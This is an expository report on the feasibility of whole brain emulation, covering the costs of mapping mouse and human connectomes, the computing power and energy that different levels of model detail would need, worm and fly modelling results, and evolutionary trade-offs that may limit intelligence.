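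The last column shows the human labour of correcting maps made by software. The first version of the female fly's map contained millions of errors, which scientists and volunteers spent an estimated 33 years of work correcting, according to Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. The human neurons took more than three and a half hours each. For one pyramidal cell of the mouse cortex, which has a long and finely branched axon, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours, which covers only the part of the axon near the cell.

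### The price of a mouse brain

The standard estimate for scanning a whole mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the research charity Wellcome. As Schons summarises it, the scan would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, cost $200–300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years. On its page about the report, Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

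Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds $800 million from the same estimate for aligning the images and tracing neurons with software, which brings the total to about $8–22 billion. Payne attributes more than 95% of the total to proofreading, but this is true only at the top of the range. At the bottom, the share is about 86%.

Schons now claims that the whole map could be made in about five years for $100 million, 80 to 220 times less than the earlier estimate. He bases this on three advances: expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google. All three work on small samples, but nobody has used any of them to map a whole mammalian brain at the necessary resolution.

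Expansion microscopy has produced images fine enough to trace every neuron in a small volume. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 method called LICONN, which expanded mouse tissue sixteenfold and imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, and 75 microscopes would take five. Faster optics could reduce the number of microscopes needed. Another team has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour channel, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron.

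Protein barcodes give neurons distinguishable labels. Viruses carry genes into living neurons, and each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins that antibodies later reveal as colours. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, software can look for the same combination on the other side. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, tested its version, PRISM, on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, where automatic tracing was eight times more accurate than with a single-colour method.

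That sample was about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. PRISM's 18 proteins allow 262,144 combinations, so in a brain of 70 million neurons, about 270 neurons would share each combination. Software could often tell these apart by their position, and more proteins would help. Delivery is harder because the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues mention, as a recent advance, an intravenous virus that reaches 5–20% of the brain's cells.

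PATHFINDER takes electron microscope images, proposes many ways of joining fragments, and assesses which of the resulting shapes look like real neurons. Its developers report that it speeds up proofreading by up to 84-fold. However, they tested it on high-quality images of mouse cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that researchers still have to confirm the gain on other datasets and kinds of microscope. This includes images of expanded tissue.

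Together, these advances would bring the price close to $100 million only in the best case. An 84-fold saving would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to $83–250 million. Payne expects light microscopes to cut imaging costs by 90%, to $20–30 million, and better software to cut the $800 million for alignment and tracing to $8–80 million. The total would be roughly $110–360 million. Schons's figure is slightly below this range, though barcodes might also save proofreading labour that PATHFINDER does not.

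The people building these tools disagree about how close a mouse connectome is. In December 2024, Payne predicted one within five years, provided E11 Bio could image about ten times more tissue each year. Michał Januszewski, the first author of the PATHFINDER paper, is more cautious. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, April 2026) described reconstructing whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach".

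### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, some 2,500 times that of a mouse brain. If every cost grew in proportion to volume, the mouse estimates would become:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | $200–300 million | $500–750 billion |
| Proofreading at 2023 productivity | $7–21 billion | $17–53 trillion |
| Raw images | 500 petabytes | 1.25 million petabytes |
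| Everything, at Schons's price | $100 million | $250 billion |

Proofreading might grow more slowly than this, because a human brain has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Scaling by neurons would halve the cost, to $9–26 trillion. No plausible budget covers that, so mapping a human connectome depends on automating nearly all of the proofreading.

The raw images would come to 1.25 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give 2–2.8 zettabytes because they allow two bytes per voxel instead of one. Google Research judged a zettabyte to be beyond existing technology when it announced its work on the mouse brain. A zettabyte would also take up a noticeable part of the world's digital storage, which one estimate put at 16 zettabytes in 2025.

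Compression makes storage a much smaller problem. One method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the images of a human brain to about 10,000 petabytes. The largest data centres already hold several thousand. Payne reports that keeping the raw images of a mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. At the same rate, images of a human brain would cost $2.5 trillion to store uncompressed and about $20 billion compressed. The project would have to compress the images as they arrived, and researchers could not recover any detail that the compression had removed.

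Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. Scaling up Wellcome's mouse figures of 20 microscopes for five years by a factor of 2,500 gives a similar result, 25,000 microscopes for ten years. The forum post that proposed 16,000 light microscopes for one year assumed much faster optics.

X-rays can already image large volumes quickly. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE images a cubic millimetre per minute, and at that rate a human brain would take a little over two years. But its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, so the images show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses.

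Some of the savings expected for mice may not carry over to people. Living cells must make the barcode proteins, so a person would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death. Expansion protocols typically start from sections 50 to 70 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so technicians would have to cut about 2,400 to 3,300 sections, many of them as wide as the brain itself, and expand them all without tearing or distorting the tissue. Nobody has tried expansion near this scale. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, expect that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible but consider human ones a more distant goal.

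### Does the price trend reach $100 billion?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report that Schons helped to write, uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, or $1.16 for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron.

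This is a 165-fold fall in about 39 years, or a halving about every five years. At that rate, the further 86-fold fall needed to reach $1.16 would take about 34 years, until roughly 2059. The summary's chart has the price approaching $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months. The historical trend doesn't support that date, which depends on the new methods working as well in whole brains as they do in small samples.

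Price per neuron also understates how far the price still has to fall, because human brains have more tissue per neuron. A larval zebrafish has at most about 800 cubic micrometres of brain per neuron, and a human has about 14,000. The price per unit of volume has to fall about 1,500-fold from the zebrafish level. At $1.43 per neuron, Schons's $100 million mouse would achieve most of the required fall in price per neuron. But a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain, so at the same price per cubic millimetre it would cost $250 billion, or $2.90 per neuron.

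A 34-year extrapolation from a few animals is weak evidence, and software costs can fall much faster than the cost of the early, hand-traced maps did. But scanning a human brain with today's methods would cost orders of magnitude more than the $100 billion target. A finished mouse connectome would give the first actual cost of mapping a whole mammalian brain.

### What a static map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where the synapses are, but little about how strongly each one affects the next neuron. That depends partly on which chemical messenger the synapse releases and which receptors receive it. How readily a neuron fires depends on the ion channels in its membrane, which the images don't identify either. Expansion microscopy can add some of this information, and researchers have located more than 20 kinds of protein in a single piece of mouse brain, but not across a whole brain.

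A map of a brain's structure also doesn't show its activity. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse over sessions totalling nearly 20 hours, then mapped the same tissue after the mouse died. No comparable dataset exists for people. The best probes record about a hundred human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. Modellers would therefore have to infer most of a human brain's activity from its structure. A scan also captures that structure at only one moment, and synapses can change within minutes.

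### Why scanning has to wait until death

No known instrument can image a living human brain in enough detail. Electron microscopes need fixed, stained tissue and image only thin sections or exposed surfaces. Light scatters in living tissue, so even the deepest-reaching light microscopes see only 1 to 1.3 millimetres below the surface, while the middle of a human brain lies more than four centimetres down. X-rays pass through the brain easily, but the dose needed to show fine detail damages the tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging is safe and covers the whole brain, but the scans behind Fudan University's simulation had voxels three millimetres wide, each large enough to contain 27 million billion voxels 10 nanometres wide.

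The brain therefore has to be preserved before anyone can scan it. Chemical fixation preserves the shapes of neurons and their synapses, along with structures inside the cells such as the tiny sacs that hold chemical messengers. It also keeps many proteins intact enough for antibodies to bind to them later, but it does not preserve electrical activity.

It is uncertain how well these methods would work on an entire human brain. Researchers obtained the cubic millimetre of human cortex fresh from a patient undergoing epilepsy surgery. A whole brain would come from someone who had died, and the chemicals would have to reach every part of it before the cells broke down. Staining is difficult even in a mouse brain, which is smaller than a cubic centimetre. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) listed staining a mouse brain evenly and cutting it without losing any sections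 among the problems still to solve.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers can section, expand and image fixed tissue over any length of time. A well-preserved brain could therefore, in principle, be stored for decades until scanning becomes affordable. But nobody yet knows which molecular details an emulation needs, and no later scanner could recover details that preservation had destroyed.

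## How much biological detail and computing power would a working emulation need?

A scan has to capture only the details that an emulation will use, but nobody yet knows which those are. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the computing power needed at each of several levels of detail. At the coarsest level, software would imitate what each part of the brain achieves, as conventional AI programs do. At the finest, it would calculate quantum effects inside molecules.

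### The levels and their power needs

Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected a working emulation to need one of three intermediate levels of detail. The least detailed of these, a spiking network, tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each synapse. An electrophysiological model divides every neuron into compartments, which are short pieces of membrane, and calculates the voltage, currents and ion concentrations in each. A metabolic model adds the concentrations of about a hundred substances per compartment. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, while two others thought early emulations might have to include how proteins combine and where they sit in the cell.

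| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) | Date, fast trend | Date, slow trend | Power at 10¹³ FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 2019 | 2042 | 100 kW |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 | 2033 | 2068 | 1 GW |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2044 | 2087 | 1 TW |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 2048 | 2093 | 10 TW |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2111 | 2201 | 10³⁰ W |

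Each date is the year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time. The fast trend assumes that a dollar buys ten times as much supercomputing power every 3.7 years. The slow trend assumes that the same increase takes 6.4 years, the figure Sandberg and Bostrom found for ordinary computers. The dates do not account for whether a brain scan would be available to run.

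Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the FLOP/s by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. A metabolic model tracks 10¹⁸ concentrations, and at 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second it needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two of the other entries don't follow from their own inputs. The spiking network has 10¹⁵ connections, each needing ten operations a thousand times per second, so it needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s rather than the listed 10¹⁸. The electrophysiological model has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per millisecond, so it needs 10²¹ FLOP/s rather than the listed 10²². The corrections reduce the gap between these two levels from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their numbers were rough, and a tenfold error moves a forecast date by only about four to six years.

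The power figures are optimistic because they assume 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which today's chips reach only with low-precision numbers. An emulation may need more precision, because a neuron's voltage jumps within a fraction of a millisecond when it fires, and rounding errors can build up over the many small steps needed to simulate this. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about a seventh as many operations per joule as the figures assume, which raises the first three to 700 kW, 7 GW and 7 TW. Its general-purpose circuits, which handle 32-bit numbers, perform about a hundredth as many, which raises them to 10 MW, 100 GW and 100 TW. For comparison, 100 GW is a twelfth of American generating capacity, and 100 TW is five times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

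Better chips could cut the power needed for the three levels to about 3.4 kW, 34 MW and 34 GW, at the limit Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips. But simulating every molecule would be impractical on any conventional chip. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it would take the output of about 2,600 suns. Even at Forethought's thermodynamic ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, it would take more than ten billion times the energy humanity uses. Without very efficient reversible computers, emulation is possible only if a coarser level of detail is enough.

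### How the dates have held up

In 2022, the American supercomputer Frontier became the first to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the standard public ranking. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2019 date was for a $1 million machine of that speed, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. With 600 times the money, a buyer should have had one in about 2009 on the fast supercomputer trend, ten years before the $1 million date, and in 2024 on the slow trend. The supercomputer forecast was therefore about 13 years too early, and the slower one was about two years too late.

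On the slow trend, a computer able to run an electrophysiological emulation would cost $1 million in 2068, or $600 million in about 2050. AI companies have moved faster than this trend by using shorter numbers and spending more. Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, can in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a brain model could work with numbers that short, Colossus would have 100 times the computing power in the roadmap's requirement for a spiking network, but only 1% of its requirement for electrophysiology.

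### Memory and communication

Memory and data transfer are now bigger hardware problems than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, the peak speed of chips has tripled about every two years. Every two years, the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for chip speed, 110-fold for memory speed and 29-fold for link speed. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan, an American supercomputer with a peak of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, has more processing power than the roadmap's spiking network needs but only two-thirds of the memory.

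Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirements of two kinds of model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The other gives each neuron five compartments with realistic ion currents, and synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use. They conclude that one modern graphics chip could run a fly's brain, that a mouse's would need a fairly small cluster, and that a human's would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus.

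Simulating the synapses takes most of the computing power. Simulators usually update the whole model every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second. At ten operations per update, 10¹⁴ synapses require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Simulating 86 billion neurons with five compartments each, at about 1,200 operations per millisecond per compartment, adds only 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

An event-driven simulator avoids much of this computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. A synapse that receives one spike per second is idle in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. The neuron itself can hardly ever be skipped, because its 10,000 synapses together deliver an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average. If the computation for synapses becomes negligible, the total falls about twentyfold, to the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the neurons, or about two hundredfold if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect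 savings of several orders of magnitude, but they warn that managing the queue of events can cancel much of the gain in large, densely connected networks that fire often.

Some chips are built to work this way. Hala Point, a machine that Intel supplied to Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but providing 10¹⁴ synapses would take at least 780.

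Simulating a body and its surroundings would take less than a thousandth of the computing power that the spiking network needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete body would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that.

### What 146 megawatts would buy

If one H100 can simulate a million neurons, simulating a human brain would take 86,000 chips. At 1.7 kW each, including the chip's share of other equipment and cooling, they would draw about 146 MW, which is a seventh of a large power station's output and seven million times the power a brain uses.

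The assumption is reasonable for a fairly simple model. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a digital neuron with its synapses takes 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold a million neurons if each needs no more than 80 kilobytes. Simulating them would use at most 15% of the chip's general-purpose computing capacity. Memory therefore determines how many chips are needed, and a model that used less memory per neuron would need fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, 16,000 to 32,000 chips could hold the whole brain, and they would draw 27 to 55 MW.

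A more detailed emulation would need more power. Some models divide a neuron into hundreds of compartments, and if a hundred times as many compartments took a hundred times as many chips, the power would rise to almost 15 GW. Neither of Zanichelli and colleagues' models includes long-term learning, so an emulation built like them could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a brain model without any synaptic change would be severely confused and permanently unable to remember new events.

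The 146 MW figure also assumes that the chips can run the simulation in real time. The Fudan University simulation, which put about six million neurons on each chip, ran 120 times slower than real time. Spreading the neurons over more chips leaves each chip with less to calculate but requires more communication between chips. If 86,000 H100s were slowed by the same factor, they would use nearly 5 megawatt-hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

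### What a simple model may leave out

The necessary level of detail is unknown partly because neurons do more than add up their inputs. Their input branches, called dendrites, can combine signals so that parts of one cell act like small networks. A model that treats the cell as a single point misses this effect. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, dividing the model neuron into two to five compartments seems to reproduce it in many situations, but nobody has shown that this holds across a whole brain.

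Chemical signals can also bypass the wiring. Neuromodulators change how neurons respond, often far from the cells that release them. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected researchers to find more. Some spread widely, such as nitric oxide, which can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres through tissue, past a great many synapses.

In an experiment on the worm *C. elegans*, which has one of the simplest nervous systems known, researchers activated individual neurons in the head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also communicated through chemicals released outside synapses. Even a perfect connectome would therefore have given wrong predictions about how signals travel in the worm.

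Glia, the brain's supporting cells, may also influence computation, and most models omit them. Long-term learning is a bigger gap. Synapses change over minutes and hours, depending on the timing of spikes, calcium inside the cell and which genes the cell switches on. Models can reproduce these changes under particular laboratory conditions, but they are hard to check in a living brain because the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue. Memory seems sensitive to such chemistry. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that act on one type of receptor, can prevent people from forming memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might likewise seem normal for an hour and then behave less and less like the person it was copied from.

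Some of the relevant chemistry is hard to see in a scan. Certain "silent" synapses lack a receptor they need to respond normally, yet look the same as working ones under an electron microscope. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. If many such relationships exist, a model could infer much of the chemistry from shape, and the scan would need fewer molecular labels.

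### Can molecular detail be averaged away?

Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is a level below which smaller details stop mattering. In a computer, the exact currents in a transistor don't affect a calculation as long as each one counts clearly as a 0 or a 1, so an emulator can ignore the currents and copy the bits. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep changing the large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones accurately while ignoring the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

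The physicist Richard Jones argues that there is no reason to expect the brain to have a level of description at which an emulation could ignore the underlying physics. Engineers separate bits from currents on purpose, so that they can design software without thinking about electrons. The brain evolved without a designer, so it could have come to rely on any physical effect that happened to help. Jones also points out that molecules themselves process information, for example when a protein changes shape in response to a signal. In his view, the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, and a map of neurons and synapses misses most of what happens.

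Small disturbances can have large effects. Researchers have influenced an animal's decision about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences grow until the outcome is unpredictable.

The usual reply is that cells already cope with a lot of noise. Molecules collide at random, and a synapse contains so few copies of some of them that their numbers fluctuate widely. Most spikes that reach a synapse don't trigger a release of chemicals. Cells also replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, while memories can last for decades. Whatever stores a memory has to survive all this, so it can't depend on the exact position of each molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from the original. It would do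 something the person might have done, though not exactly what they would have done.

This reply has some support from worms, which behave in broadly similar ways even though up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. But this only shows that many different wirings can produce a normal worm. Emulating a particular person requires capturing how that person differs from others, and those differences may lie in details that a model of a typical brain could safely average out.

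Noise is a reason to ignore the movements of single molecules, which removes the impossible last row of the table, but it is not a reason to ignore concentrations. The average amount of a protein in a synapse can stay steady while individual molecules come and go, and that average may store a memory. Even if Jones is wrong about individual molecules, an emulation might therefore still need the protein level of detail, at 10²⁶ FLOP/s. About 200 substances take part in changing synapses, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that many of them perform the same few basic functions, which a model could represent with a few variables. Until experiments settle how much detail is needed, plausible power requirements at 10¹³ FLOP per joule range from 100 kW to 10 TW.

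### Tests on a worm

Researchers can measure how much detail an emulation needs by building models of small animals and checking where the models fail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Nobody has yet convincingly emulated *C. elegans*, although it seemed an ideal candidate because researchers had mapped its nervous system decades before and it has few enough neurons for an ordinary computer to simulate.

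The volunteer project OpenWorm, launched in 2011, combined the connectome with models of the worm's muscles and body. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back, so it can't react to what it touches. Researchers have made direct electrical measurements of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to estimate others from related channels in other animals.

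A Chinese model called BAAIWorm closed this loop in 2024. Its simulated worm senses a chemical, moves towards it in a realistic zigzag, and senses the change that its movement causes. But the model includes only 136 neurons, and its makers checked just five of them individually against electrical recordings. They adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled that of real worms, so the resemblance is partly built in. Many other combinations of strengths might have fitted equally well.

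Other researchers left out the biological detail and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that extending this to 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

These failures come from missing measurements, such as synapse strengths and the effects of chemical signals, not from a lack of computing power. But the worm may be a misleading guide to larger brains, because many of its neurons send gradually varying signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signalling outside synapses. A mammal's brain might be easier to model neuron by neuron, though it has vastly more neurons to measure.

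### Rodents and flies

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, took the opposite approach, modelling small parts of a rodent's brain in great detail. An early model had about 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and 100 million synapses. The project later published a model of 4.2 million rat neurons, about 2% of the animal's brain. No one had mapped the wiring of such a large piece of tissue, so the modellers generated connections from statistical rules, producing a model of typical rat tissue rather than a copy of a particular rat's. Schons credits the project with useful tools and data, but notes that several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. Because the project had no complete brain model to connect to a body, it could not test whether its level of detail was enough to produce an animal's behaviour.

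The most encouraging result is a 2024 model of the adult fruit fly's brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues built from its connectome. The model's more than 127,000 neurons followed simple rules, without detailed chemistry. It still predicted how known circuits for feeding and grooming respond, and experiments on real flies supported these predictions. A simple model built from an accurate connectome can therefore predict a lot about short reactions that depend mainly on wiring. The tests did not cover learning, moods or differences between individual flies, where chemistry is more likely to matter.

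In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented an embodied fly, a brain model connected to a simulated body. Such demonstrations are easy to overrate because the brain model may not produce the movement. NeuroMechFly, a widely used virtual fly body, could walk, groom and fly before anyone connected it to a simulated brain, using control programs that engineers wrote or trained. If a connectome supplies the brain model's wiring but the modellers choose by hand which neurons signal "walk" or "turn left", the brain model supplies only a few commands and the control program moves the legs, so the fly can walk realistically even if much of the brain model is wrong.

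A stricter test would disturb the model and compare the results with a real animal. If silencing a neuron stops a fly from grooming, silencing the same neuron in the emulation should also stop the simulated fly from grooming, without further adjustment by the modellers. Researchers working on zebrafish larvae have a standard test of brain activity, in which a model uses ten seconds of recordings from over 70,000 neurons to predict the next thirty seconds. Behaviour needs separate tests, because a model could predict activity well for half a minute and still fail to learn or find food.

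### When experts expect a human emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that a human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological detail is enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. Schons gives a similar estimate, the late 2040s, but for a first model that would carry nobody's memories. An emulation of a particular person would take longer because it needs that person's own wiring and perhaps much of the chemistry.

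Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect researchers to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. Schons thinks this may not happen in mice until late this century, if at all. Modellers would therefore have to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply what they learn to scans of mammals' brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring the forecast dates forward.

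How quickly human emulations follow animal ones depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it were computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations to appear gradually, first of small animals and then of larger ones, as machines improved. If it is scanning or knowing how to model neurons, computers may already be powerful enough when researchers overcome it, and human emulations could follow quickly. For models as simple as the fly's, scanning or modeling now looks more likely to be the last obstacle. If emulations need the chemistry of every synapse, it could again be computing power.

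## Do evolutionary trade-offs show that intelligence is hard to build or to increase?

Intelligence helps an animal find food, avoid predators and win allies. If a small genetic change could have made our ancestors much more intelligent without harming them in other ways, natural selection should have spread it long ago. The fact that this didn't happen suggests that extra intelligence had serious drawbacks, or that evolution had no way to produce it. Biologists have proposed several evolutionary trade-offs, in which gaining more of one useful trait means having less of another, to explain why human brains aren't larger or faster. Whether machines face the same obstacles depends on what caused each one.

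### Food

The human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the two species use about the same energy per kilogram of body weight at rest, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. The human brain uses 20 W, or about 410 kilocalories a day. If a brain a third as large uses a third as much, our ancestors had to find roughly 275 extra kilocalories every day or save them elsewhere in the body.

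According to *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a better diet allowed our ancestors to have a smaller gut, which freed this energy for a larger brain. Studies of fish support the idea. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) found that guppies bred for large brains had smaller guts than those bred for small brains, but were no keener to feed and digested their food no better. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlid fish with larger brains also tend to have smaller guts and invest more in their young.

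Evidence from mammals supports the hypothesis less well. Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species, including 23 primates, and found that neither the gut nor any other energy-intensive organ tended to be smaller in species with larger brains. Those species did tend to have less body fat, as *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports. Fat is a reserve against hunger, so large-brained mammals may have given up some of that reserve to support their brains. Intelligent animals may also have found food more reliably and so needed less fat.

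Correlations of this kind are fragile. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites a link that Pitnick and colleagues found between brain size and mating system. The result changed when other researchers accounted for one more variable, how the animals' bodies had adapted to finding food.

The energy a brain needs may depend more on its number of neurons than on its size. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A human brain has about ten times as many neurons as a rodent brain of the same size would, which explains why it uses 20% of the body's energy. According to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, people have about 16 billion neurons in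 the cortex, more than elephants and whales, which have larger brains.

In 2012, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel modelled how much energy a primate can get from raw food in the hours it has for feeding, and concluded that primates must trade off body size against number of neurons. On their account, great apes can't eat enough to support both a large body and as many neurons as a human has, and our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the model's assumptions about diet and rejects the link with cooking. Even if the model is right, it describes a limit on gathering food, which a change of diet was enough to relax.

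### Birth

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A wider pelvis would make birth easier, but the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn thought it would make walking less efficient, and he called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. A newborn human's brain is 28% the size of its mother's, while the average for other primates is 43%, according to *Take it to the limit*. Washburn's explanation is that a more developed brain wouldn't fit through the pelvis.

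Critics have tested the claim about walking. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* describes experiments by Warrener and colleagues, who found no sign that women's slightly wider pelvises make them less efficient walkers or runners than men. Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that pregnancy ends when the mother can't supply any more energy. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends Washburn's idea, but accepts that human pregnancy is about as long as expected for a primate of our size. A 2026 review, *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, gives a role to both the pelvis and the mother's energy supply.

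The dispute matters for human biology, but it has little bearing on machines because, on either account, the limit comes from growing a brain inside another animal. That limit is not evidence about what a larger brain could do once it existed.

### Heat, delay and noise

There is less evidence that the difficulty of cooling a brain with warm blood limited its size. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* discusses temperature as one possible influence on human brain evolution. It also cautions that a larger brain isn't always better, because cognition also depends on how the brain's parts connect.

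Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. A thin axon without insulation carries a signal at about one metre per second, so it would take about 170 milliseconds to carry one the 167 millimetres from the front of a human brain to the back. That is longer than the 100 milliseconds or so in which a person can respond to something. Thick, insulated axons can carry signals more than ten times as fast, but they take up space and push the neurons they connect further apart.

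Thinner axons would save space and energy, but they would be unreliable. An axon carries its signal by opening channels in its membrane that let charged atoms through, and these channels also open at random many times a second. One stray opening has no serious effect in an axon of normal width, but it would often set off a false signal in a much thinner one. Castelvecchi's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that evolution seems to have made axons nearly as thin as they can be.

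Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, treat such cases as examples of a general trade-off between accuracy and energy. Random fluctuations limit how much information a neuron can encode, and an efficient brain uses the simplest representation that is accurate enough for the purpose. This trade-off depends less on the details of biology than the other claimed trade-offs do.

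### Costs within cognition

Some drawbacks of higher intelligence may be mental. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't smarter already, given that simple molecular changes seem able to improve memory. They answered that more of a mental ability isn't always better, either for the task at hand or for other tasks.

Attention shows how too much of an ability can harm the task itself. Someone working towards a goal has to decide when to give up and try something else. Suppose that t seconds on one goal bring a total payoff of F(t), that each further second brings less than the one before, and that switching goals takes T seconds. The best time to switch, t*, satisfies:

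F′(t*) = F(t*) ÷ (t* + T)

The left side is the payoff per second from staying a moment longer. The right side is the average payoff per second, including the time lost in switching. Staying is better while the left side is larger, and the best time to leave is when the two are equal. Hills and Hertwig illustrated this with a switching time of five seconds and the payoff F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), for which the best time to switch is about three seconds. Staying for ten seconds instead lowers the average payoff per second by more than a third, and leaving after one second lowers it by more than a quarter.

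A drug that lengthens attention should therefore help people who switch too early and harm people who already stay long enough. Some experiments fit this prediction. In one, by Randall and colleagues, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a word-association test, and low scorers improved while high scorers got worse.

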